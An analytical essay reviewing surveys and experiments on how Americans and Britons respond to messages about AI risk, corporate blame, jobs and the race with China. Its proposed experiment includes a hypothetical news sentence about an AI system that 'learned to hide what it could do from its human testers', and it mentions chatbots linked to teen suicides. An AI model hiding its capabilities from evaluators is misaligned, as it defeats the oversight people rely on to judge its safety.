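The Institute for Family Studies' *Will Trump’s AI agenda backfire* summarises Trump's argument for the executive order as a concern that states would go too far at a time when the industry needs support to keep America competitive. Sacks says the United States should be the easiest place in the world to build AI infrastructure. Andreessen uses the appeal to children to argue for AI, calling its development an obligation "to our children, and to our future". On this view, a rule that slows AI down also harms the next generation by depriving it of the benefits.

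Some conservatives oppose heavy regulation by attacking the companies. In Townhall's *Why the Bernie-AOC AI Strategy Is a Gift to Big Tech* (2026), a former technology executive criticises Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, two left-wing politicians who want a moratorium on data centres and aggressive federal oversight. They present these measures as a blow to billionaires, but the columnist argues that the biggest companies would benefit. A conservative can therefore be hostile to Big Tech without supporting new rules. Another Townhall column, *AI Is the Issue of Our Time* (2025), urges readers to "fight back" against those companies over AI.

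These are mainly arguments against regulation that costs too much or comes from the wrong legislature. They are not a defence of a company whose chatbot has encouraged a child's suicide. The White House had also said its order would leave state child-safety laws alone. That promise may explain why the institute concentrates on children, and why it accused the White House of breaking its word over the Utah bill.

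Independent polling suggests that Republican voters lean towards regulation but have no strong attachment to state laws. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), from February and March, 48% of Republicans wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% preferred the states and 37% were unsure. In the centre's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), from the summer, 58% of Republicans thought government had done too little to regulate AI, up from 53%, and 9% thought it had done too much. A Republican can want the federal government to lead and still oppose preemption, which would forbid states to act.

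Some Republican politicians have judged it safe to disagree with Trump. Byron Donalds, then the favourite for the Republican nomination for Florida governor, told reporters he disagreed with the president on preemption, according to QOSHE's *Florida GOP ramps up AI crackdown under DeSantis* (2026), a repost of a June story from The Hill. Ron DeSantis, the outgoing governor, had already tried and failed to pass an AI "bill of rights".

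## Studies that rank many AI dangers: where corporate power falls

Three other studies put longer lists of AI dangers or arguments before Americans. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, had people compare 18 messages to find out which would move them to act. Travis M., in *Study Report*, asked people how worried they were about 16 dangers, for Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making. In 2024 the research group AI Impacts tested whether reading a single argument changed people's estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out or disempower humanity, and published the results as *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*

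None of the three studies has a separate category for the dishonesty, greed or reckless racing of AI companies, so they can't show whether blaming companies works better than blaming the technology. The closest categories are inequality, concentrated power and competition.

### Jobs first, extinction last

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote their paper for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, together with the campaign agency Blue State and the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. They want voters to press for rules against catastrophic risks but doubt that talking about catastrophe will achieve this. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers outside their own experience. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of these effects for AI.

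The message test surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. It included three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. This method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In its simplest form, a message's score is (*b* − *w*)/*n*, where *b* is how often people picked it as most compelling, *w* how often they picked it as least compelling, and *n* how often they saw it.

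Messages about jobs ranked first and those about existential risk ranked last. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst.

The scores are relative. Respondents choose one best and one worst message in every question, so the scores average about zero no matter how persuasive the messages are. Existential risk could come last even if all 18 messages would make people sign a petition. Adding one very good message about AI companies would also lower the scores of the others.

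Sampling error is a minor problem, because respondents saw each message about 3,500 times in total. A bigger problem is that only three messages represent each theme. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it pulled its theme's score below zero, although the other two averaged about zero. A single badly written message about inequality or extinction could have lowered its theme's score in the same way.

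Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find messages that would make respondents sign a petition or contact a representative, and they describe the results as showing which themes can "mobilize" people. But the test recorded which messages people chose, and nobody had to sign anything. The paper's focus groups also give reason to doubt the winning message, which was about jobs. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to political action, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. The evidence for messages about children is more consistent, because participants repeatedly brought up teenagers who had died by suicide after talking to chatbots.

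The paper also overstates how badly existential risk did. Its abstract calls this the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", and the think tank repeats the claim in its summary, *From catastrophic to concrete*. In the detailed results, existential risk was worst or second worst in most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Not every message about catastrophe failed. The message about weapons of mass destruction beat the one about inequality, which is the theme closest to an argument about companies. The weapons message appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. This result doesn't count against blaming companies, because someone can worry that AI will widen the gap between rich and poor without thinking that its developers have done anything wrong.

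The organisations had reason to test a theme about companies. In a Seismic Foundation survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries in June 2025, 42% said AI developers don't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% said they do. A focus group participant in Illinois complained that rich people and "tech bros" only "see dollar signs". Many others criticised social media companies and their leaders. People were evidently willing to blame the industry, but the message test didn't measure whether blaming it would move them to act.

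### Worry about power and worry about wealth

The Clearer Thinking study is more relevant to the question because one of its 16 items mentions corporations. In October 2025, 403 Americans recruited through an online platform rated their concern about each danger from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). About half saw only a one-sentence definition of each danger, and the rest also read a longer description with examples. The table shows the items most relevant to companies, power and loss of control.

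| Rank of 16 | Concern | What the short definition describes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Authoritarian control | Regimes or "powerful entities" use AI for surveillance and suppression |
| 4 | Loss of jobs | AI replaces human labour on a large scale |
| 5 | Concentration of power | A few individuals, corporations or governments monopolise advanced AI |
| 7 | Ceding control to AI | AI runs more and more of society, and people lose control of decisions |
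| 9 | Plagiarism | AI reproduces creative work without permission or credit |
| 11 | Inequality | The gains from AI go mostly to wealthy or influential parties |
| 13 | Superintelligence | AI far surpasses people in every domain and gains the power to shape civilisation |

Misinformation ranked first and scams second. Concentration of power ranked above both dangers that involve losing control to AI, but it was only two places above gradually ceding control and eight above superintelligence. Superintelligence may have ranked lower partly because its definition begins with the words "The hypothetical scenario", while the definition of ceding control describes something already under way. A campaigner could use the same list to argue that corporate power worries people much more than runaway AI, by citing superintelligence, or hardly more, by citing ceding control.

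The rankings also exaggerate differences in concern. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, a shorter version of the report, Travis M. says that the top three dangers were well ahead and the next 12 were close together. Every item in the table except authoritarian control is among those 12. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, each average has a margin of error of about 0.12 points, so a gap of two places means very little.

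Concentration of power isn't purely an argument about companies either. Someone who fears a government monopoly on AI would give it the same rating as someone who fears OpenAI. The longer description does focus on companies, using the example of a hypothetical firm whose AI systems do the work of a billion people. But it includes no claim that any firm lies or cuts corners, and a scrupulous company with the same monopoly would have just as much power.

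Elsewhere the study describes companies' conduct as something AI does. In its short definition of plagiarism, AI uses protected work without permission, although developers choose the training data. Plagiarism ranked ninth, whereas in Britain the Copyright recording, which blamed "US tech firms led by billionaires", had the highest later rating of the five recordings. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute this to the mention of billionaires. The ranking study's only explicit complaint about the profit motive is in the longer description of relationships with AI, an item that ranked 15th and compares an AI partner to a person secretly working for a company that wants your money.

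The results by political outlook are more useful to a campaigner who wants support from both sides. More conservative participants were less concerned about inequality, but the correlation was weak, at −0.22, and accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. Travis M. found no correlation stronger than 0.15 between conservatism and concern about concentrated power. This fits the Navigator and Blue Rose surveys, in which the parties divided over billionaires and large fortunes but much less over technology companies. But Travis M.'s sample was small, and three-quarters of participants claimed at least moderate knowledge of AI.

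### Why a high rank is not persuasive force

A concern rating, like agreement with a statement, doesn't show how much an argument would change anyone's views. A worry can also have no clear connection to the law a campaign wants. For example, someone afraid of scams may want more police work against fraudsters but have no view on safety tests for AI developers.

A danger may rank low because people have hardly considered it, in which case a good argument could change many minds, or because they have considered and dismissed it. We can't tell which from the ranking alone, or from the low scores of the Long-term message in the *UK AI Compass*. In randomised experiments by the University of Zurich with more than 10,000 people, texts about existential threats increased fear of them, though present harms still worried people more, according to an announcement reposted by WordDisk.

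The Clearer Thinking study included a small experiment in which randomly chosen participants saw longer descriptions of the dangers. Their average concern was 0.14 points higher on the five-point scale, which was not statistically significant. The sample is too small to support Travis M.'s conclusion that more detail doesn't meaningfully increase concern. If people's average scores have a standard deviation of about 0.85, the result is compatible with anything from no effect to a rise of about 0.3 points. The result is also an average over all 16 dangers, so it doesn't show whether the longer description of corporate power raised concern more than the one of superintelligence.

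### Arguments that changed estimates of extinction

To measure how arguments change people's estimates of AI risk, AI Impacts surveyed about 570 people in four polls, 500 of them in the main one. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered". They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

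The group set out the ten real arguments in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. An eleventh text served as a control. It was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

The argument about competition is that rivalry can lead to outcomes that none of the rivals want, as with nuclear weapons, and that AI will make such rivalries more intense. It covers how AI could worsen competition of every kind, even among well-meaning competitors, so it differs from the similar-sounding charge that AI companies are racing recklessly. A longer version, *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics*, gives the example of firms using AI to find pesticides whose harms are harder to trace to them, which puts pressure on their rivals to do the same.

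Competition was among the worst arguments at raising people's estimates. The three best were:

- AI could give some people enough power to impose a future that most others would consider catastrophic;
- AI could help people develop and spread other dangerous technologies;
- AI could speed up events until people can no longer control them.

Arguments about the systems themselves came next, including the claims that AI could pursue goals at odds with human welfare and that it could dominate people as people dominate other animals. But the argument that nobody understands how AI systems work internally did about as badly as the argument about competition, and an appeal to expert opinion did worst.

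The top result was for the argument that people who seem reasonable today might make terrible choices if they had far more power. This argument locates the danger in powerful people, but it doesn't involve a particular company or depend on anyone being greedy or dishonest, so the result is weak support for arguments that blame companies.

The ranking is also fragile. If the 500 people were divided evenly among the 11 texts, about 45 read each one, and a fifth of that group is only nine people. Overall, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it the same. The average estimate rose about 1.3 percentage points from 24%. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice, so some apparent changes of mind were imprecise answers.

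The control text, an irrelevant passage about music, indicates how noisy the results were. It was third worst at raising estimates, and competition did about as well. Yet participants rated the music passage the third most compelling of the 11. One participant rated an argument four out of five for being compelling and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. Compellingness scores could therefore mislead a campaign that used them to choose its message.

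### What happened when people saw counterarguments

In the first AI Impacts poll, each argument came with counterarguments. Below the argument about AI pursuing its own goals, for instance, participants read that the same reasoning seems to apply to corporations, which would then have to be an existential risk too. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged, though many who lowered it had called the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later polls, estimates rose overall.

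The counterarguments are the most likely explanation. If upward and downward moves were equally likely, a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur only about 1% of the time. But AI Impacts changed the material between polls instead of randomly assigning people to see counterarguments, so other differences between the polls may have contributed. The later rise is less certain than the fall, because in the main poll about 100 people moved up and 75 moved down, a gap that chance alone would produce about 7% of the time.

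Participants also read no reply to the counterarguments, whereas a campaigner could answer an opponent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) studied an event where the speaker could reply. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard in March 2026 on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

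Among the 89 people who answered the survey both before and after, the average estimate of existential risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. Among those who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

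The book's title is purely an argument about the technology. Trippenbach and colleagues cite it as a line that most people are likely to dismiss because it reminds them of death. The Harvard audience did not dismiss it, but its members had chosen to spend an evening on the subject and already put the risk at about 50%. The study had no control group, and Soares, who gave the talk, was also a co-author of the study. Attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with the talk they had just heard. The survey question also asked them to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so some of the high estimates may reflect what people expect from unrestrained companies.

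## Academic and institute experiments with randomised messages

The best evidence on whether arguments about AI change political views comes from a survey of 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran it between 10 October and 4 November 2024 and published it as *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* through RFBerlin, an economic research institute. They preregistered the study, filing their plan publicly in advance. They randomly assigned each person to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political speech about automation and AI, or no speech. Respondents then said whether policymakers should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

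### Three speeches about AI and jobs

Each speech came from an unnamed, fictitious politician. The last two columns give the difference from the control group in percentage points.

| Speech | Forecast | Promise | Want intervention | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Higher productivity, new jobs, more creative work | Promote automation and AI | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | Uncertain: these gains, or job losses with most benefits going to "tech tycoons" | Promote AI and protect workers | +4.0 | −3.5 |
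| Pessimistic | Fewer jobs, worse conditions and lower pay, with benefits increasingly going to "tech tycoons" | Protect workers from automation and AI | +6.7 | +0.8 (not significant) |

None of the speeches accuses a company or its owners of wrongdoing, and the tycoons appear only as people who will gain. Most of the predicted harm would remain if a scrupulous public laboratory had built the systems, so the pessimistic speech is mainly an argument about the technology, and it concerns work rather than loss of control.

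The speech, a technology argument, raised the share of people who wanted policymakers to intervene by almost seven percentage points, from 64% in the control group. It also raised the share who gave job losses as a reason by 12 points.

Only the optimistic and balanced speeches reduced willingness to sign, although the study's title and abstract say that "politicizing AI" reduces the potential for mobilisation. With a margin of error of about 2.5 points, the pessimistic speech could have lowered willingness slightly or raised it by about three points. These results give campaigners little reason to fear that warning people about AI will make them less willing to sign. The drop was clear only in the United States, where the optimistic and balanced speeches each reduced willingness by about five points. None of the three speeches had a significant effect on willingness in Germany or Italy.

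Battiston and colleagues suggest their results explain why politicians had avoided the subject. By the 2026 midterms, American candidates had evidently decided it was worth raising.

### Careful readers and missing readers

People who read a speech, unlike those in the control group, had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. The three speech groups ended up 16% to 20% smaller than the control group, and the people who gave up at this point tended to be younger, poorer and less educated. Battiston and colleagues reweighted the sample to correct for this and got similar results. Reweighting can't correct for differences that the survey didn't measure, such as patience.

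They also report that the effects roughly double among people who made fewer than three mistakes on the questions, and suggest that the main results may therefore be too low. But this check removes careless readers only from the speech groups, so part of the increase may come from comparing careful readers with a control group that still includes careless ones.

The problem matters most for effects that appeared whichever speech people read. One measure combined support for stronger regulation of AI and social media with support for breaking up the big technology firms. Among those who passed a separate attention check, it rose by 2.4 points after the optimistic speech, 4.8 after the balanced one and 2.5 after the pessimistic one. The optimistic speech never mentions tycoons, yet it raised this measure about as much as the pessimistic speech, which does. The mention of tycoons may therefore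 not explain the increase. Any speech on the subject may remind people that they want rules, or the people who stayed may have been keener on policies of every kind.

Comparing two speeches avoids the difficulty, because both groups of readers answered similar questions. The share wanting intervention was 9.3 points higher after the pessimistic speech than after the optimistic one, and willingness to sign was 3.8 points higher, with a margin of error of about 2.7.

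The study could have shown whether the tycoons made people more suspicious of companies. Respondents wrote down two reasons for or against intervention, and an AI model sorted these into eight categories, one of which was mistrust of AI companies. But the published analysis apparently combines that category with worries about security, the need for regulation and harm to humanity. The pessimistic speech had no significant effect on the combined category, though this may be because respondents could give only two reasons and some chose job losses over other concerns.

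### From willingness to signatures

About 43% of all respondents said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% (320 people) did. Respondents had to wait until the end of the survey for the link, which probably reduced the number of signatures. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues couldn't match signatures to speeches, so the experiment measures the effect of each speech on willingness to sign but not on actual signing.

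Which petition people chose is also weak evidence about blame, because the pessimistic and balanced petitions both mention tech tycoons and ask for protection for workers.

About two months later, a follow-up of 2,991 respondents showed no detectable difference between the groups in support for intervention or for any particular policy. Respondents had read a speech only once, which is much less exposure than a campaign provides, and in the meantime Donald Trump had won the presidential election and the German government had collapsed. Still, a seven-point gain measured within minutes is not evidence of a lasting change.

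Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences by political ideology. That is encouraging for anyone who wants an argument about AI and jobs to reach both left and right, though the study doesn't show whether an attack on the companies would. The pessimistic speech did raise willingness to sign by 6.7 points among people over 65, but this was one of a dozen subgroups, so the result may be due to chance.

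### What FrameWorks measured, and what it published

The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that advises campaigners on wording, came closer to testing criticism of companies. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults. The surveys ran from July 2022 to March 2023, so most or all of them predate the wide public use of chatbots. In August 2026, the institute published a guide for campaigners based on the findings, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI*.

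Respondents read one of 32 short messages or went straight to the questions. Each group had about 225 people if the groups within each survey were the same size. The questions covered bias in AI, misconceptions about AI, support for regulation, the importance of the issue and "collective efficacy" (the belief that people can solve a problem together).

The published effects mostly concern understanding. Each figure is a percentage change in a group's average score compared with the control group.

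- Explaining that AI reproduces flaws in its data lowered belief that AI is unbiased by about 3%.
- Describing the people who choose data, write programs and interpret results lowered belief that AI doesn't need humans by roughly 4% to 6%.
- Saying that AI "amplifies" society's biases lowered belief that AI is unbiased by 4%.
- Saying that AI "echoes" society's biases raised belief that biased AI causes harm by 1.75%, which was not significant. A version about powerful people raised it by 6.5%, which was.

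The echo messages are the most relevant to blame. Both begin by describing AI as a computer process that depends on people. In the first version, society is biased and AI repeats its biases. In the second, "the powerful have lots of control" and AI repeats their interests. The second version did better, which suggests that naming powerful people can make a harm easier to grasp.

That evidence is weak, because FrameWorks Institute compared the versions with the control group but not with each other. A significant effect and a non-significant one may differ only by chance, especially in groups this small. The version about power is also roughly a quarter longer. FrameWorks also tested the "amplify" message with and without the language about power, but its charts don't show whether that language helped there too.

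These surveys also make so many comparisons that some results could look significant by chance. Comparing 32 messages with a control group on five sets of questions makes 160 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about eight would look significant even if no message had any effect, and FrameWorks doesn't describe a correction for this.

None of the published survey results shows that a message increased support for regulation or belief in collective action. FrameWorks asked about both, including whether citizens should be able to sue AI companies and whether companies should publish independent audits of their data, but it published only the questions and not the answers. The messages may have had no effect on those answers, or FrameWorks may have published only the results that supported its advice, since the charts appear under a heading about data supporting its recommendations.

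The advice to present AI as an issue of social power has a weaker basis than the other recommendations. According to FrameWorks Institute, people who read about systems of power began to suggest data transparency and better regulation of the industry. FrameWorks interviewed people before and after they read, in a round with 50 participants and no control group. People who spend longer discussing a problem with an interviewer may think of more solutions whatever they read.

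FrameWorks also tested appeals to fairness, rights and justice, and recommends justice because it helped people see that biased AI harms marginalised communities. But all three messages include the complaint that "private interests and profits" come before the public's interests, and a demand for corporate accountability. Comparing them could show which value works best alongside criticism of companies, but not whether the criticism helps.

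FrameWorks' guidance on companies appears inconsistent. The online summary recommends "moving away from narratives centered on corporate interests", while the report's sample message on social power begins with "a handful of powerful companies". The two are consistent if FrameWorks wants campaigners to mention companies and then move on to what the public can do. The published results of its experiments don't show that this order works better.

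FrameWorks wanted people to worry less about an AI takeover and more about bias, an aim that many campaigners on frontier AI would not share. It recommends telling people that AI isn't conscious, which seemed to reassure those who feared a takeover in interviews and focus groups. But this isn't a sound reason to feel reassured, because a system need not be conscious to do damage that its makers can't stop. A campaign about loss of control could weaken its own case by using this wording.

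### Human rights and antitrust in 2021

An older experiment tested whether liberals and conservatives respond to different complaints about technology firms. In July 2021 YouGov surveyed 1,200 Americans for two political scientists, who showed most of them an invented news story and then asked whether big technology firms should face stricter regulation. The stories weren't about AI. In the human rights version, firms gathered and shared personal data without clear rules to protect privacy. In the antitrust version, they were too large and faced too little competition, which left consumers with worse service.

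The researchers also varied whether the complaint came from a United Nations expert on privacy, the campaign group Privacy International, or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency that enforces competition and consumer protection law. About 170 people read each of the six resulting stories, and a control group read none.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Liberals and Democrats would respond more to human rights, conservatives and Republicans to antitrust | No significant difference between the two complaints in either camp |
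| International sources would persuade liberals and Democrats but not conservatives and Republicans | Liberals and Democrats supported regulation most after an international source, conservatives and Republicans after the FTC |
| International sources would do better among people who favour international cooperation | These people supported regulation more than others did after an international source, but not significantly more after the FTC |

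None of the six stories produced a significant overall effect. One reason is that 71% of respondents agreed that the firms should face stricter regulation, which left little room for persuasion. Another is that everyone, including the control group, first read an introduction that mentioned concerns about consumer data and competition. The experiment therefore measured what a full story adds to a short version of the same complaints. Many readers also missed the theme or source of their story. About 80% of those who read the antitrust story could identify its theme afterwards, compared with 60% for the human rights story, and only half of those who read about Privacy International remembered the source.

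The researchers go too far in concluding that antitrust messages made conservatives more supportive of regulation, because they reported no significant difference between the complaints when they divided people by ideology or party. The results for international sources also need care, because internationally minded people who support regulation more than others after reading a United Nations warning may have done so before reading it.

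Even so, the pattern matters when comparing messages about AI companies. If one argument comes from an agency that Republicans trust and the other from an organisation they dislike, a gap between the parties may have nothing to do with blame. A test has to keep the messenger the same or vary it independently of the argument. Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, varied the messenger independently in an American experiment on bias, jobs and language models, but their abstract gives no results.

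### A test that changes only the culprit

A decisive experiment would vary only the message's explanation of who or what caused the harm, and keep the harm, the proposed remedy, the messenger and the length the same.

Suppose every participant reads an invented news item that begins, "An AI system shut down the computers of three hospitals for two days," and ends, "Powerful AI systems should have to pass independent safety tests before release." The researcher can vary the two 14-word sentences in between independently.

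| | Blaming sentence | Neutral replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Company | The company that built it had cut its safety testing short to save money. | The three hospitals serve about half a million people across two neighbouring rural counties. |
| Technology | The system had learned to hide what it could do from its human testers. | The shutdown began early on a Tuesday morning and ended late on the Wednesday. |

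Four groups each read a different version of the message, which blames the company, the technology, both or neither. A fifth group reads nothing. Everyone then says whether they support a law requiring the tests.

Let *C* be 1 if the item blames the company and 0 if it doesn't, and let *T* do the same for the technology. Support among readers is *α* + *βC* + *γT* + *δCT*. Here *α* is support when the item blames neither, *β* is the effect of blaming only the company, and *γ* is the effect of blaming only the technology. The difference *β* − *γ* shows which of these raises support more, and *δ* is the difference between the effect of blaming both and the sum of their separate effects. Campaigners need *δ* because real messages often blame both. The fifth group shows whether an item that blames neither has any effect.

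The researcher should repeat the comparison with several harms, not just one hospital story, and with at least one other remedy, such as a limit on how powerful systems may become. If compulsory testing is the only remedy, the company sentence could win because it suits that remedy. Compulsory tests are an obvious response to a company that cuts tests short, but they might look useless against a system that can fool its testers. Some differences will remain, since a deceptive machine may be more frightening than a careless firm. The researcher should measure these differences rather than try to remove them, because they are part of how each argument affects people.

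Participants should also say whom they hold responsible. The questionnaire for *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) has a suitable format, in which people rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by their responsibility for a mistake. If readers of the company version don't rank the developer higher than other readers do, the message didn't shift blame, and its effect on support for the law provides little evidence about the effect of blaming companies.

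If support is around 60%, the experiment would need about 4,200 people in each group, or 21,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gap between two versions. With groups the size of those in the three-country experiment, it could reliably detect a gap of just under four points. With 225 people per group, as in the FrameWorks surveys, the gap on a yes-or-no question would have to be about 13 points to be detected reliably. If the experiment included a follow-up some weeks later, it would have to start with more people, because some would drop out.

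Researchers already use the method on related questions. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people in seven countries to choose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied in their purpose, whether they were national or international, and whether "government authorities" or "technology firms" would develop the rules. People generally preferred public rules to self-regulation by companies. The study varies who writes the rules, not who caused the harm, but it shows how to isolate a single actor. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment registered in June 2026, also randomises a video and information about capital separately, and measures support for regulating AI.

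The table shows how far the experiments in this section are from the ideal.

| Experiment | Main change between versions | What else changes | Published effect on support for regulation or intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battiston and colleagues | Forecast for jobs | The promised policy; tycoons appear in two speeches | From −2.6 to +6.7 points |
| FrameWorks Institute, "echo" | Biased society or powerful people | Length | None published |
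| FrameWorks Institute, "rigged system" | The wealthy and powerful, or big corporations | Some details of the harm | None published |
| FrameWorks Institute, "vision" | With or without criticism of companies | Length | None published |
| 2021 experiment, source | Organisation making the complaint | Almost nothing | No significant overall effect |
| 2021 experiment, complaint | Privacy or competition | The harm and the remedy | No significant overall effect |

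None of these experiments has one version of a message that blames a company and another that blames the technology. The same is true of the Blue Rose videos and the Institute for Family Studies' candidate experiment.

The "vision" messages come closest to measuring *β*, the effect of blaming companies. One describes people working together to create a future in which AI serves the public. Another puts a paragraph before nearly the same text, accusing companies of using "low data standards or irresponsible programming practices" while putting profits first. FrameWorks tested a second pair that differed in the same way. Comparing the messages would show whether criticising companies raised support for regulating them, although the added paragraph also makes the messages longer and the harm is bias rather than loss of control. FrameWorks collected the answers more than three years ago and could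 publish them without another survey.

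## The charge of reckless racing, and the reply about China

Of the three charges against AI companies, reckless racing depends least on anyone's character, because competition can push even careful leaders to cut safety. People who make this charge want to stop the race. The usual reply is that a country should try to win it, because a country that restrains its companies will lose its lead to China.

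### How competition can make companies cut safety

Suppose two companies are building similar AI systems, and whichever releases first earns 100. Each can test its system fully or cut the tests short to save time. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first, worth 50 on average. If only one cuts its tests, it is certain to be first. But each company that cuts its tests makes an accident more likely, which costs each company 20 on average.

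| Invented earnings (A, B) | B tests fully | B cuts tests |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 50, 50 | −20, 80 |
| A cuts tests | 80, −20 | 10, 10 |

A earns 30 more by cutting its tests, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both cut their tests and earn 10 each, although they would have earned 50 each if both had kept them. In general, if the prize is *V* and each company that cuts its tests lowers both companies' earnings by *d*, a company gains *V*/2 − *d* by cutting, whatever its rival does. The calculation includes harm to the public only if the companies have to pay for it.

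A company that promises to be careful on its own loses, but a law that makes both companies test leaves both better off. This may be why some executives want governments to act. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that leaders of frontier AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Those executives can also answer the charge of recklessness by saying they would slow down if their rivals had to. A critic can reply that nobody forced them to enter the race.

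The argument about China uses the same table. If B is a Chinese company, an American law binds only A, whose earnings fall from 10 to −20 while B keeps cutting its tests. President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he is concerned that China would gain an advantage. In September 2026 he argued that the United States must beat China in the AI race, according to Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026). The Institute for Family Studies tested a similar argument, Sacks's statement about helping American companies win.

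Whether the reply is right depends on facts that the word "race" leaves out. If American companies are a year ahead and the tests take two months, they can test and still release first. If China would accept the same rules, a treaty could bind both countries as a law binds companies. And if accidents are harmful enough (*d* above 50 in the example), cutting tests isn't worthwhile even against a rival that cuts them.

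### American dependence and Chinese competition in the UK AI Compass

Besides playing recordings, the British survey randomly assigned each person one of three versions of a question. The neutral version asked how important it was that the United Kingdom "develop its own artificial-intelligence capabilities". The American version added "rather than relying on technologies from the United States", and the Chinese version added "before China does".

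| Version | Extremely important | Very | Moderately | Slightly | Not very important at all | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 25% | 28% | 20% | 10% | 7% | 9% |
| American wording | 34% | 29% | 19% | 7% | 5% | 7% |
| Chinese wording | 32% | 23% | 18% | 8% | 10% | 9% |

Diffusion adds the top two answers, which gives 53% for the neutral version, 63% for the American one and 55% for the Chinese one. The American wording added 10 points over the neutral version, and the Chinese wording added two. In marginal seats, which the winning party took by fewer than three points in 2024, the gains were nine points and one point respectively.

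Stone gives the wording above in a chapter on digital sovereignty, but a later chart in the same study presents what are evidently the same answers as responses to a question about the importance of "strong laws to regulate AI", with the same two endings. In both places, 23%, 45% and 36% of Alarmed Populists chose "extremely important", and the other five groups match to within a point. The first description is much more plausible, because British technology is an alternative to American technology and laws are not. So the American wording probably raised support for building AI in Britain, not for regulating it.

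The national gain from the American wording is large enough to be real. If the whole sample is as precise as a simple random sample of 1,300 people, the difference between two versions has a margin of error of about 6.5 points, so the two-point gain from the Chinese wording could easily be chance. In the marginal seats, only about 155 people answered each version, so the margin of error is at least 11 points and even the nine-point gain there is uncertain.

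Diffusion concludes that mentioning China polarises people, because more chose "extremely important" (up seven points) and more chose "not very important at all" (up three points). The first increase is probably real, but the second is within the margin of error. Some people may also have objected to the wording, since China already had advanced AI and Britain could hardly have developed it first.

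The two rivals did appeal to different voters. Among people who intended to vote Green, naming the American rival raised the share choosing one of the top two answers by 20 points, while naming the Chinese rival lowered it by three. Among those who intended to vote Reform, naming the American rival raised the share by four points and naming the Chinese rival raised it by 16. The share of Reform supporters who chose "extremely important" almost doubled when the question mentioned China, from 24% to 47.5%. Diffusion warns that naming the wrong rival "backfires", but the evidence is weak because the biggest fall, of eight points, was among people who had voted Green in 2024, and only about 55 of them answered each version.

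None of this tests the charge of reckless racing, because neither wording mentions companies competing with each other or cutting safety. The American version is about depending on a foreign supplier. The Chinese version describes a race between countries, which encourages people to want Britain to hurry. It made Reform supporters keener to build AI, which is a warning for campaigners who want restraint. These voters might also want strict rules, but the question didn't cover that. Diffusion reports a similar pattern from its research in the United States, where mentioning China made working-class populist groups more supportive of investment in American AI.

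Diffusion nevertheless says that its message about American dependence "outperforms" the message about runaway AI. This claim compares a change in answers to a survey question with scores for a recording, which are on a different scale. The survey did not compare the two messages directly.

The survey also found that "AI technology companies" had a net favourability of −24, while "US AI technology companies" had −33. Diffusion writes that adding "US" lowered opinions in every attitude group, but Stone's chart shows the Uncertain Middle rating the American companies six points higher. Much of the overall fall came from Hopeful Regulators, whose rating dropped from +38 to +6. Calling the companies American may therefore strengthen an argument against them in Britain, but it is of little use to an American campaign.

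### Who describes AI as a race

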